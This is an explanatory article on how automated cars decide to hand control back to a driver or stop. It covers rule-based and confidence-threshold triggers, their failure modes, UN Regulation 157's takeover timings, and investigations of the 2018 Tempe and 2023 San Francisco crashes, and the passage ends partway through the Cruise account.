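# When automated cars hand over control: rule-based and confidence-threshold triggers for disengagement, and the driving context they miss

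## How an automated car decides to give up control

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a vehicle, within set conditions, without a person supervising it. Robotaxis and motorway features that let the driver look away from the road run on such systems. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a person must supervise it at all times.

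Systems of both kinds meet situations they cannot handle, such as a failed radar, snow-covered lane markings, or a police officer waving traffic across a solid line. A person must then take over, someone elsewhere must advise the car, or the car must stop. A trigger is the condition that makes the system request help or begin to stop. When the help must come from the driver, the trigger produces a takeover request, which signals that the driver must resume control. United Nations rules call this signal a transition demand. Engineers use "disengagement" to mean an unplanned end to automated driving in which a person takes control.

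### Who has to respond

The engineering association SAE International defines the industry's usual scale of automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation with no limits on where it works). The levels describe the role that people are supposed to play, so someone who has stopped watching the road at Level 1 or 2 still counts as the driver.

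At Level 2 (driver assistance), the supervising driver has to respond and may get no notice. In SAE International's example of a simpler steering feature, the camera fails and the feature switches itself off at the same moment as it shows a malfunction message. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must stay ready to take over, and the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the takeover request. Under ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Motorway chauffeur systems (MCS)* (2026), a new standard for Level 3 features, the car likewise performs the full driving task in its motorway lane, provided that a person is there to take over.

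At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to respond to a request to take over. A driverless vehicle may request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives it information or advice but does not steer it. If the trip cannot continue, the system itself must bring the vehicle to a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition.

It is unclear how good that stop has to be. SAE International accepts a halt in the current lane as well as a pull-over to the shoulder, depending on the fault and the surroundings. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objected in a blog post that this makes the definition of Level 4 circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a given system can manage, every system that can stop at all achieves it, and Level 3 disappears. The Center proposes judging the stop by what a working system could have achieved in the same vehicle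 on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is acceptable because a working system could do no better. If the car loses its sensors when it hits a deer and stops in its lane, the system has failed, because a working one would have reached the shoulder.

A disengagement is system-initiated when a trigger fires and the system hands over control, and driver-initiated when the person takes over unasked. Definitions in the research literature, such as the one in *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025), cover both. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites earlier work in which test drivers started 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or because they did not trust the car enough to wait. A driver-initiated disengagement may therefore mean that the system missed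 something, or only that the driver was nervous.

Even the order of events in a takeover can be hard to determine. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reviewed 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems on real roads, excluding those in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Where the driver braked or steered, that action came before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. But the median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake commonly switches the assistance off. The remaining third can't all be counted as system-initiated, since a driver can also cancel with a button and brake afterwards. The figures do show that many takeovers begin with the driver braking or steering while the system still reports itself as engaged.

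### From sensors to steering

Most automated driving software runs as a sequence of stages, and a trigger can be placed at any of them. Some developers now train one network to replace several stages, which leaves fewer intermediate points to check, but what a trigger can measure is still easiest to see by looking at separate stages.

The process begins with the car's cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Health checks test whether each sensor is sending data, and whether the data arrive on time and look plausible. In an example from SAE International, a Level 3 system whose radar has failed issues a takeover request and keeps driving at reduced speed while the driver gets ready.

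The next stage is perception. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes this module as turning raw sensor data into a coherent representation of the outside world. In practice, this is a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a speed and often a confidence score. Perception is the first stage where these scores are available, and some monitors watch only this stage.

Prediction then estimates where the other road users will be over the next few seconds. The software can compare that estimate with the car's own expected path to check for a coming collision. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has an emergency braking module that works this way. According to Autoware's *Autonomous emergency braking*, the module predicts the car's path, collects the obstacles, estimates the speed of the closest one, checks for a collision and, if necessary, sends an emergency stop signal.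 The check compares the distance to that obstacle with a calculated safe distance. The module checks only the closest point, according to TIER IV's *Autonomous emergency braking*, because if that point is safe, everything behind it is safe too.

The planner chooses what the car will do, such as changing lanes or stopping at a line, and works out the exact path and speed. Sometimes it finds no acceptable path or produces one that makes no sense, and either failure can also trigger a handover. Autoware's *Planning Validator* describes a last check before the plan goes to the controls. The check tests whether the plan is too old, whether its shape is sound, and whether it leads to a collision at an intersection or with a vehicle behind. By default, however, the module passes an invalid plan on unchanged and reports the error to the diagnostics. A developer has to change the setting to make it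 fall back on the last valid plan.

The last stage is control, which turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Faults in the vehicle itself show up at this stage. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 car that pulls to the left because of a bad brake caliper. The system corrects the course and keeps driving until it can stop safely.

Alongside the whole chain, a separate check covers the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recounts how researchers turned this domain from a written description into something a car can monitor as it drives, so that it can reduce its performance before it reaches a limit. Some limits, such as a speed or a boundary on a map, are easy to check, but others are matters of degree. SAE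 International gives the example of a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines. When the lines fade, the system continues for a short while with the help of a digital map and the car in front. When they fade again for longer, it issues a takeover request. SAE gives no figure for how long is too long and leaves it to the system to determine when a change in conditions calls for a handover.

### Rules and thresholds

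These checks come in two kinds. A rule-based trigger fires when a stated condition on measured quantities is met. Time to collision makes a simple example. It is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

TTC = gap / closing speed

With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 3 seconds. A rule that triggers below 2.5 seconds, the threshold Wang and Zhou use for a low safety margin, would trigger half a second later if neither vehicle changed speed. Other rules use timers. Autoware's *Emergency handler*, an older page of the project's documentation, describes a car that makes an emergency stop if a status message does not arrive for more than 0.5 seconds, and begins a safe-stop manoeuvre if 10 seconds pass after a takeover request.

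A confidence threshold is the confidence score below which the system warns, asks for help or hands over control. Suppose a camera model labels a shape on the road as a cardboard box with a score of 0.62, and the developers have set the threshold at 0.70. The car then slows down and asks a remote assistant. The threshold is only as reliable as the scores' calibration, which is how closely they match the model's actual accuracy. About 90% of judgements with a score of 0.9 should be right.

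Many designs use both rules and confidence thresholds. In the set-up of *Injecting Conflict Situations in Autonomous Driving Simulation using CARLA* (2025), for instance, the car issues a takeover request when it reaches the limits of its design domain and also when a conflict makes it uncertain. A rule uses a measurement of the car or the road, and developers must have foreseen that this measurement would matter. They don't have to foresee every hazard with a confidence threshold, because it applies to the model's own output, but the confidence score covers only the questions they trained the model to answer.

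Manufacturers rarely publish their triggers or thresholds. The values above come from an open-source project that any developer can adjust, and they don't show what carmakers or robotaxi companies use. For production cars, outsiders mostly have to infer the trigger from the car's behaviour. Wang and Zhou had video, pedal and steering data and the engagement status of factory systems, but not the internal signals that show which vehicle a carmaker's system has chosen to follow. They examined 323 takeovers in which the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of these, the vehicle visible on the video was missing from the recorded signals, or appeared there late or inconsistently. They could not tell whether the fault lay in a sensor, the tracking software or the carmaker's controller.

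### Four ways a trigger can fail

A trigger may never fire. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) and other research on warning displays for drivers use the term "silent failures" for cases where the system goes wrong and gives no warning. At Level 2, the supervising driver is supposed to catch these failures. At Level 3, the driver may be reading and can notice them only from how the car behaves. A driver can feel the car lurch to one side when a tyre bursts, but gets no such cue if the car is driving smoothly into a closed lane.

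A trigger may also fire too late. In *Test Results of the Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB) Module in Real Life*, a report on the Autoware project's discussion pages, a test vehicle drove at an obstacle at 10 km/h with the default settings and hit it. The rule fired as written, but the software looked for obstacles only along its predicted path, which was too short. By the time the obstacle appeared on that path, the remaining distance was already less than the safe distance. At the default braking rate of 2.5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 1.5 metres to stop from that speed, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take hold. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the general requirement that a monitor must step in before the safety margin is used up, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and braking.

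When a person has to take over, their response time adds to the delay, and it varies widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 in another, with an average of 2.72. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 550 metres in 19.79. The distributions also have a long tail of drivers who respond slowly, so a request that leaves enough time for the average driver will come too late for some.

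A missed trigger is a case in which the situation called for a handover or for help, but the trigger came too late or not at all.

The opposite error is the false trigger, a handover, stop or request for help that the situation did not call for. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts unnecessary interventions against a monitor because they reduce the time the perception system is available. Liang and colleagues also point to research in which drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then decide not to respond. Sending every request early is therefore not enough to solve the problem of late requests.

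Developers can trade missed triggers against false ones by moving a cut-off. If the system requires more confidence to keep driving, it will request a takeover more often, with fewer misses but more needless requests. Moving the cut-off can't separate a dangerous scene from a harmless one, however, if both produce the same score.

Finally, a trigger can fire correctly and the car can still respond wrongly if the person it asks for help gives a wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator NTSB, describes such a case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car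 drove past the bus.

A fallback manoeuvre can fail even when no human is involved. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 failed runs under randomised faults, and in all 30 the fallback had started but proved insufficient. The monitor had mostly worked, but the manoeuvre that followed could not always rescue the trip in dense traffic or on awkward road layouts. Autoware's *Fail-safe* includes a state for a safe-stop manoeuvre that has failed and left the vehicle in an unsafe condition. From that state, the software can switch to another manoeuvre, for example from a comfortable stop to an emergency stop. The standard configuration does not use the option to pull over to the side of the road.

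### A car stopped in the lane

Many of the hardest cases depend on semantic context, which is what the things in a scene together mean for driving, such as who is directing traffic, whether a lane is closed, or why a vehicle has stopped. For example, an automated car may come up behind another car standing still in the lane, eight metres ahead. The stopped car may be the last in a queue for a traffic light hidden by a van, or its driver may have parked there and gone into a bakery.

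A car waiting in a queue and a parked car can be the same distance ahead, and both have a speed of zero. The perception model may correctly label each one a car with a score of 0.99. Yet the automated car should wait behind the queuing car and go around the parked one when the other lane is clear. If it mistakes the parked car for a queue, it blocks the street. If it makes the opposite mistake, it pulls out past a line of waiting traffic towards a junction.

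The car does not know the reason for the stop. Measuring the same quantities more accurately would not help, because they were never in doubt. SAE International's definition of remote assistance includes a similar example. A driverless vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, and a person looking through its cameras sees an empty bag and tells it to proceed. The car may have judged the size correctly. In another of the document's examples, emergency workers are sending traffic off a motorway after a crash, and a Level 3 system issues a takeover request. The example depends on the system having recognised what the people on the road are doing, which is the difficult part.

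Developers have tried to infer why a vehicle has stopped from cues that a car can measure. Popular Science's *Everything self-driving cars calculate before changing lanes* reported that cars from two start-ups, nuTonomy and drive.ai, treated a vehicle standing only partly in the lane as likely to stay there. NuTonomy also used local knowledge of where deliveries tend to happen. Digital Trends' *How GM's Cruise self-driving cars navigate around double-parked vehicles* reported that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, considered hazard lights and how long the vehicle had been standing. These cues help, but they are indirect evidence of the reason and can mislead. For example, drivers switch on their hazard lights when they double-park, but some also do so at the tail of a motorway jam.

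When in doubt, nuTonomy's cars assumed that the vehicle ahead had paused only briefly and waited behind it. Popular Science called this caution typical of the industry. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a San Francisco passenger who once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. By late 2025, the passenger found that Waymo's cars readily went around such obstacles, so the default has shifted, at least at that company. A car waiting behind a double-parked vehicle can pass every check described above, because its sensors work, the gap is safe, the label is right and the plan to stay put is valid. A developer can add a timer that calls for help after a minute at a standstill, but it will also go off at a long red light.

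## The United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems

Carmakers publish few of their triggers, but the minimum set for one kind of Level 3 system is public. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while the driver does something else. According to United Nations treaty records, the regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original text capped speed at 60 km/h, but the current version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists four later supplements on matters such as data records and lane changes. Their summaries mention no change to the handover times.

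The regulation also sets minimum conditions of use for every car approved under it. The driver can activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. The system's self-check must find no fault, the data recorder must be working, and the weather and the road must be suitable. Each manufacturer declares a top speed for its system, which may exceed 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself during an automatic stop. Countries can add their own steps. Great Britain, for example, keeps a list of self-driving vehicles for use there, which the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains.

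### What obliges the system to request a takeover

If one of those conditions lapses during the drive, the system must generally request a takeover at once. The regulation also lists specific events and sets a time for the request in each case.

| Event | When the takeover request is due |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as the motorway exit on the route | Early enough for the car to stop by itself before it gets there |
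| Unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle or a load falling from a truck | On detection |
| Failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection |
| Driver out of the seat | After more than one second |
| Driver's seat belt unbuckled | At once |
| Driver apparently unavailable | After 15 seconds of warning at the latest |
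| Driver brakes, accelerates or signals a turn firmly enough to rule out an accident | At once |

A driver counts as available only after showing at least two separate signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control. If a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, the system may take 30 seconds to detect this and then warn for another 15 before it asks the driver to take over. Ten more seconds must normally pass before the car may begin to stop by itself. That makes 55 seconds in all, during which the system must be able to drive safely.

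### From the request to a standstill

A takeover request begins with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on the car's screens stops, and a picture of hands on a steering wheel shows the driver what to do. Meanwhile, the system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it generally must not stop unless traffic or an obstacle requires it.

The warning must escalate within four seconds, and if the car is moving, it must include something the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, the automatic stop that ends in a minimal risk condition. This can start no earlier than ten seconds after the request. In a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

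During the manoeuvre the hazard lights flash, and the car aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It must stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. Once it has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the engine.

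For a planned event, these figures determine how early the car must issue the request. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared. If it does not slow down while it waits for the driver, it must issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit, which is easy when the exit is on a map.

An unplanned event may leave much less time. For a top speed of 130 km/h, the regulation requires the sensors to detect a target at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds. The regulation bases this range on braking at 5 metres per second squared, which would stop the car in about 130 metres, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. If the car first detects a blocked lane at 150 metres, it can stop in time, but it will do so before the driver's ten seconds are up, so the system cannot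 rely on the driver to deal with the obstacle.

The wide spread of takeover times that Liang and colleagues cite is a problem for any fixed time budget. The overall average falls within the first four seconds, but participants in the slowest study took 19.79 seconds on average, almost twice the ten-second minimum. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 715 metres in that time, nearly five times the required detection range. Regulators therefore can't lengthen the budget for unplanned events unless sensors can recognise those events from much farther away.

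### The formula for a vehicle cutting in

The most exact rule in the regulation concerns another vehicle that moves into the lane just ahead. It specifies when the system must avoid a collision, rather than when it must hand over. The duty applies if the other vehicle is slower and holds its speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and if

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

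Here v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second, and TTC is the time to collision when the other vehicle's nearest front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The 0.72 seconds of visible movement must come before that moment.

The right-hand side of the formula corresponds to a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by v_rel × 0.35 metres during the delay, and by another v_rel² / (2 × 6) metres while the car brakes to the other vehicle's speed. Dividing the total by v_rel gives the right-hand side.

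If the automated car is travelling at 108 km/h and a van cuts in at 72 km/h, the closing speed is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. The time-to-collision limit is then 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. If the van enters 15 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds and the system must avoid the crash. At 10 metres, the time is only 1 second and the strict duty no longer applies. The system must still try to reduce the danger, and it may not switch itself off just because the situation has become difficult.

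Braking harder than 5 metres per second squared counts as an emergency manoeuvre. Once the danger has passed, the system carries on driving and does not have to issue a takeover request for the near miss. It must issue one after a collision that the law requires a driver to respond to, for instance by stopping.

### What inspectors can test

Rules of this kind suit a regulator because two people can apply them to the same car and get the same answer. An inspector can unbuckle the seat belt and see whether the takeover request appears, or time the warning with a stopwatch. A technical service, which carries out approval tests, checks on a test track that the sensors detect a vehicle at the distance the manufacturer has declared. The manufacturer must also declare the types of situation that will produce a takeover request, which gives the auditors a list to check.

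The car records the time of each takeover request to within a second, along with a reason, such as a planned event, a system failure or an absent driver. In cars and vans, the data must survive a serious crash. Investigators can therefore check whether the system issued a takeover request before an accident without relying on the driver's memory.

Measured quantities also help identify danger. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission reported in October 2026 on a test with SHRP2, a large American collection of recorded everyday driving. The data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers scored how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. Those are respectable scores for simple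 measures, but a trigger based on either one alone would miss some crashes or give false alarms.

### What the system has to recognise first

The regulation requires the system to "recognise all situations in which it needs to transition the control back". A switch in the buckle can detect an unfastened seat belt, but roadworks are much harder to recognise because the system has to infer from cones, signs, vehicles and people that the road is no longer being used as usual.

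When a crew has closed a motorway lane with a line of cones, the system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it identifies the roadworks, and the timed sequence begins. But if it registers the cones only as small objects beside its path, it has detected no unplanned event and issues no request. The times in the regulation run from detection, so they can't limit how long the system takes to recognise the roadworks. Waymo's robotaxis later had a similar problem on freeways.

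The sensing requirements set minimum distances in metres for detecting a target, and they require the sensors to determine the road's shape, the lane markings and the movement of traffic. They do not set a distance at which the system must recognise that a lane is closed, or a minimum confidence score for that judgement. A system could therefore meet every sensing distance and detect each traffic cone, yet fail to recognise that the cones mark a closed lane.

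The regulation also sets requirements beyond the takeover request. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, so a works truck parked across the lane should bring the car to a halt whether or not the software has recognised roadworks. It must also obey traffic rules and respond to emergency vehicles. In conditions that the regulation's collision rules do not specify, it must limit the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. The manufacturer must explain how the design prevents a single perception error from creating a hazard when no component has failed. These duties apply to many more situations than the list of events, but an inspector can't check them by timing the system's response. The evidence has to come largely from the manufacturer's own analysis and from whichever scenes the testers think to try.

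A related weakness is that the data recorder stores a reason only when the system issues a request, and a missed trigger produces no request. Investigators would have to infer the miss from another entry, such as an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a driver grabbing the wheel. If the car drove through the roadworks without incident, the log might contain nothing unusual.

### The newer rules for automated driving

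In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. These wider rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26, cover Levels 3 to 5. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they already have approval under No. 185.

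China is writing comparable duties into national law. Its mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the driver fails to take over, a Level 3 car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, and it must be able to change lanes to do so.

The new UN rules depend less on fixed figures. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that they rely more on a safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a manufacturer's evidence-backed argument that its system is safe enough. The system has to meet the standard of a competent and careful human driver, as the law firm Bennett Jones explains in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

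This changes who defines the limits of the operational design domain. Regulation No. 157 lists a few unplanned events that apply to every manufacturer. Under the draft global regulation, each manufacturer must describe its own domain, including the roads, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic context, according to the law firm Sidley in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A careful manufacturer could therefore list a police officer directing traffic as a limit, which the older regulation does not mention, but the car would still have to recognise the officer's role. *Automated vehicles* (2026), which combines the legal definitions used in the EU, Switzerland and Germany, includes the ability to recognise the domain's limits in its definition of an automated driving system. A fuller description gives auditors more to question, but it does not give the car that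 ability.

The handover procedure is also still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council argued that the new text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They proposed warnings that escalate if the driver is slow to respond. They also want the car to go straight to a minimal risk condition if too little time remains for a safe handover.

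They also want stronger evidence that the driver is ready. Under Regulation No. 157, a driver who takes hold of the wheel after a request can count as attentive just by looking mainly at the road ahead. The proposal for the new rules would let the system consider glances at several relevant places and would require an appropriate response to the handover. Such a requirement may be harder to test than to write. At the same October meeting, the United Kingdom pointed out that the new regulation has no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements.

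## Crashes in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

In two American crashes, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023, an automated car detected a person in good time but misjudged what was happening. Both cars applied fixed rules to a situation that the rules did not fit. The programmes that ran the cars have since ended, but investigators published more about these cars' triggers than companies normally disclose.

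### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car was driving along Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 72 km/h (45 mph), the speed limit. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a place with no crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h and she died at the scene.

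The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which used the car's own records.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | Drove on at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Drove on |
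| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane | Drove on |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Drove on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her |
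| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Could no longer steer around her; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Switched to manual control when the operator turned the wheel |

The car slowed slightly in the last two seconds before the crash, but at first only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

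Uber's software predicted an object's path from a goal typical of its class, such as driving along a lane, and from its tracking history, the record of where it had been. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the history and predicted the path as if the object were new. It could not infer a direction of travel from a single position, though a series of positions would have revealed a steady walk across the road. Unknown objects had no goal either, and the software treated them as stationary and counted them as obstacles only if they lay directly in the car's path.

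Even when the software kept one label long enough to build up a history, its prediction was wrong. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would travel along that lane, which is sensible for most vehicles and cyclists but did not fit a person walking a bicycle across the road.

Correctly classifying the pedestrian would have helped only partly. The software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Uber knew about this hazard, since it trained its operators to watch for people crossing between junctions, and operators told investigators that they had encountered such people during tests. Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

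### One second without braking

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Its response depended on whether the situation was an emergency, which Uber defined as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert them when the delay began.

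Uber told investigators that it had introduced the rule because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently. The rule reduced false triggers but delayed the response to real emergencies. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression might be technically reasonable, since a system under development makes mistakes. It was more critical of the suppression in combination with what followed.

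If the hazard remained after one second and the car could still avoid the collision within both limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it could not avoid the collision within those limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make an impact less severe.

In Tempe, the car had only 1.2 seconds to brake. With build-up limited to 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared. The car also travelled about 19 of the remaining 22 metres while braking was suppressed. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the start of those 1.2 seconds, without the limit on build-up, it would have reached the woman's position almost half a second later, at roughly 28 km/h instead of 63.

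Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded in the Tempe crash, with 20 variations in the woman's movement. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but when the British organisation Thatcham Research tested the standard car on a track, it also either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

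Uber had switched this system off during automated driving because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and because the brakes were not designed to prioritize between commands from two systems.

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to work as a takeover request. Even in the fastest study that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers needed 0.69 seconds on average. The operator had looked up about a second before impact, so she was probably already reacting to the woman when the alert sounded.

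### Why the changing labels raised no alarm

Unstable labels could have been a much earlier sign that the system could not identify what was ahead. But the triggers that the NTSB describes covered other conditions. The system alerted the operator before the car left the mapped area, and it could disengage suddenly after a sensor error or a system fault, such as a problem with data recording. One of its triggers had fired about 19 minutes before the crash, and the operator had taken control three seconds after that. In the final seconds before the crash, the car was on its mapped route and reported no fault.

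Whenever the software changed an object's label, it restarted its prediction of the object's path. Apparently no rule counted these changes or treated them as a sign of uncertainty. Uber expected the operator to intervene when a collision was imminent, not when the software mislabeled an object. Her tablet showed the route and the car's movement along it.

If a third change of label had triggered a handover request, the request would have come about 3.8 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that a driver had to be braking fully about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time, which would have left the operator 1.8 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake. The average takeover in the studies cited by Liang and colleagues took 2.72 seconds, so a request to the operator alone might well have failed.

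A trigger that slowed the car directly would have had a better chance. The woman's path was then about 72 metres ahead. At 4 metres per second squared, the maximum deceleration the UN regulation aims for in an automatic stop, the car needed about 50 metres to stop, plus a few more while the braking built up. But labels can also change for harmless objects, especially distant ones at night. Without knowing how often labels changed this way on Uber's ordinary test drives, nobody can say how many needless stops such a trigger would have caused.

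### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

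The operator's inattention and the trigger design were separate causes, but the design made her inattention more dangerous. Uber's rule held back the brakes, partly to give her time to act, and gave her no signal that she needed to, so it worked only if she was already watching.

Uber had done little to make sure of that. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and it had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight, and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. The agency also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

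Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When tests resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, the software kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression, raised the limit on jerk (how quickly braking can increase) to 20 metres per second cubed, and let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and two people again rode in each car.

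In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h, so this does not show that the earlier car could have done without the suppression at 72 km/h. Uber's sale of the division to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles, closed in January 2021.

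### A second collision in San Francisco

In the San Francisco crash, a driverless Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped. The decisive rule applied after this collision, when the car drove on with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) commissioned and published the fullest account, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent relied on Cruise's data. Stanford CIS (2024) objected to the annex's heavy redactions and noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The sequence of events is well documented, but much of Cruise's reasoning behind its rules is not public.

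At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise automated car with no one inside and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light at Market Street. A pedestrian was crossing the road ahead against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car struck her at 30 km/h, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had.

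The Cruise software tracked the woman for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, and consistently classified her as a pedestrian. It also tracked the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for the two were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit the woman and push her into that path.

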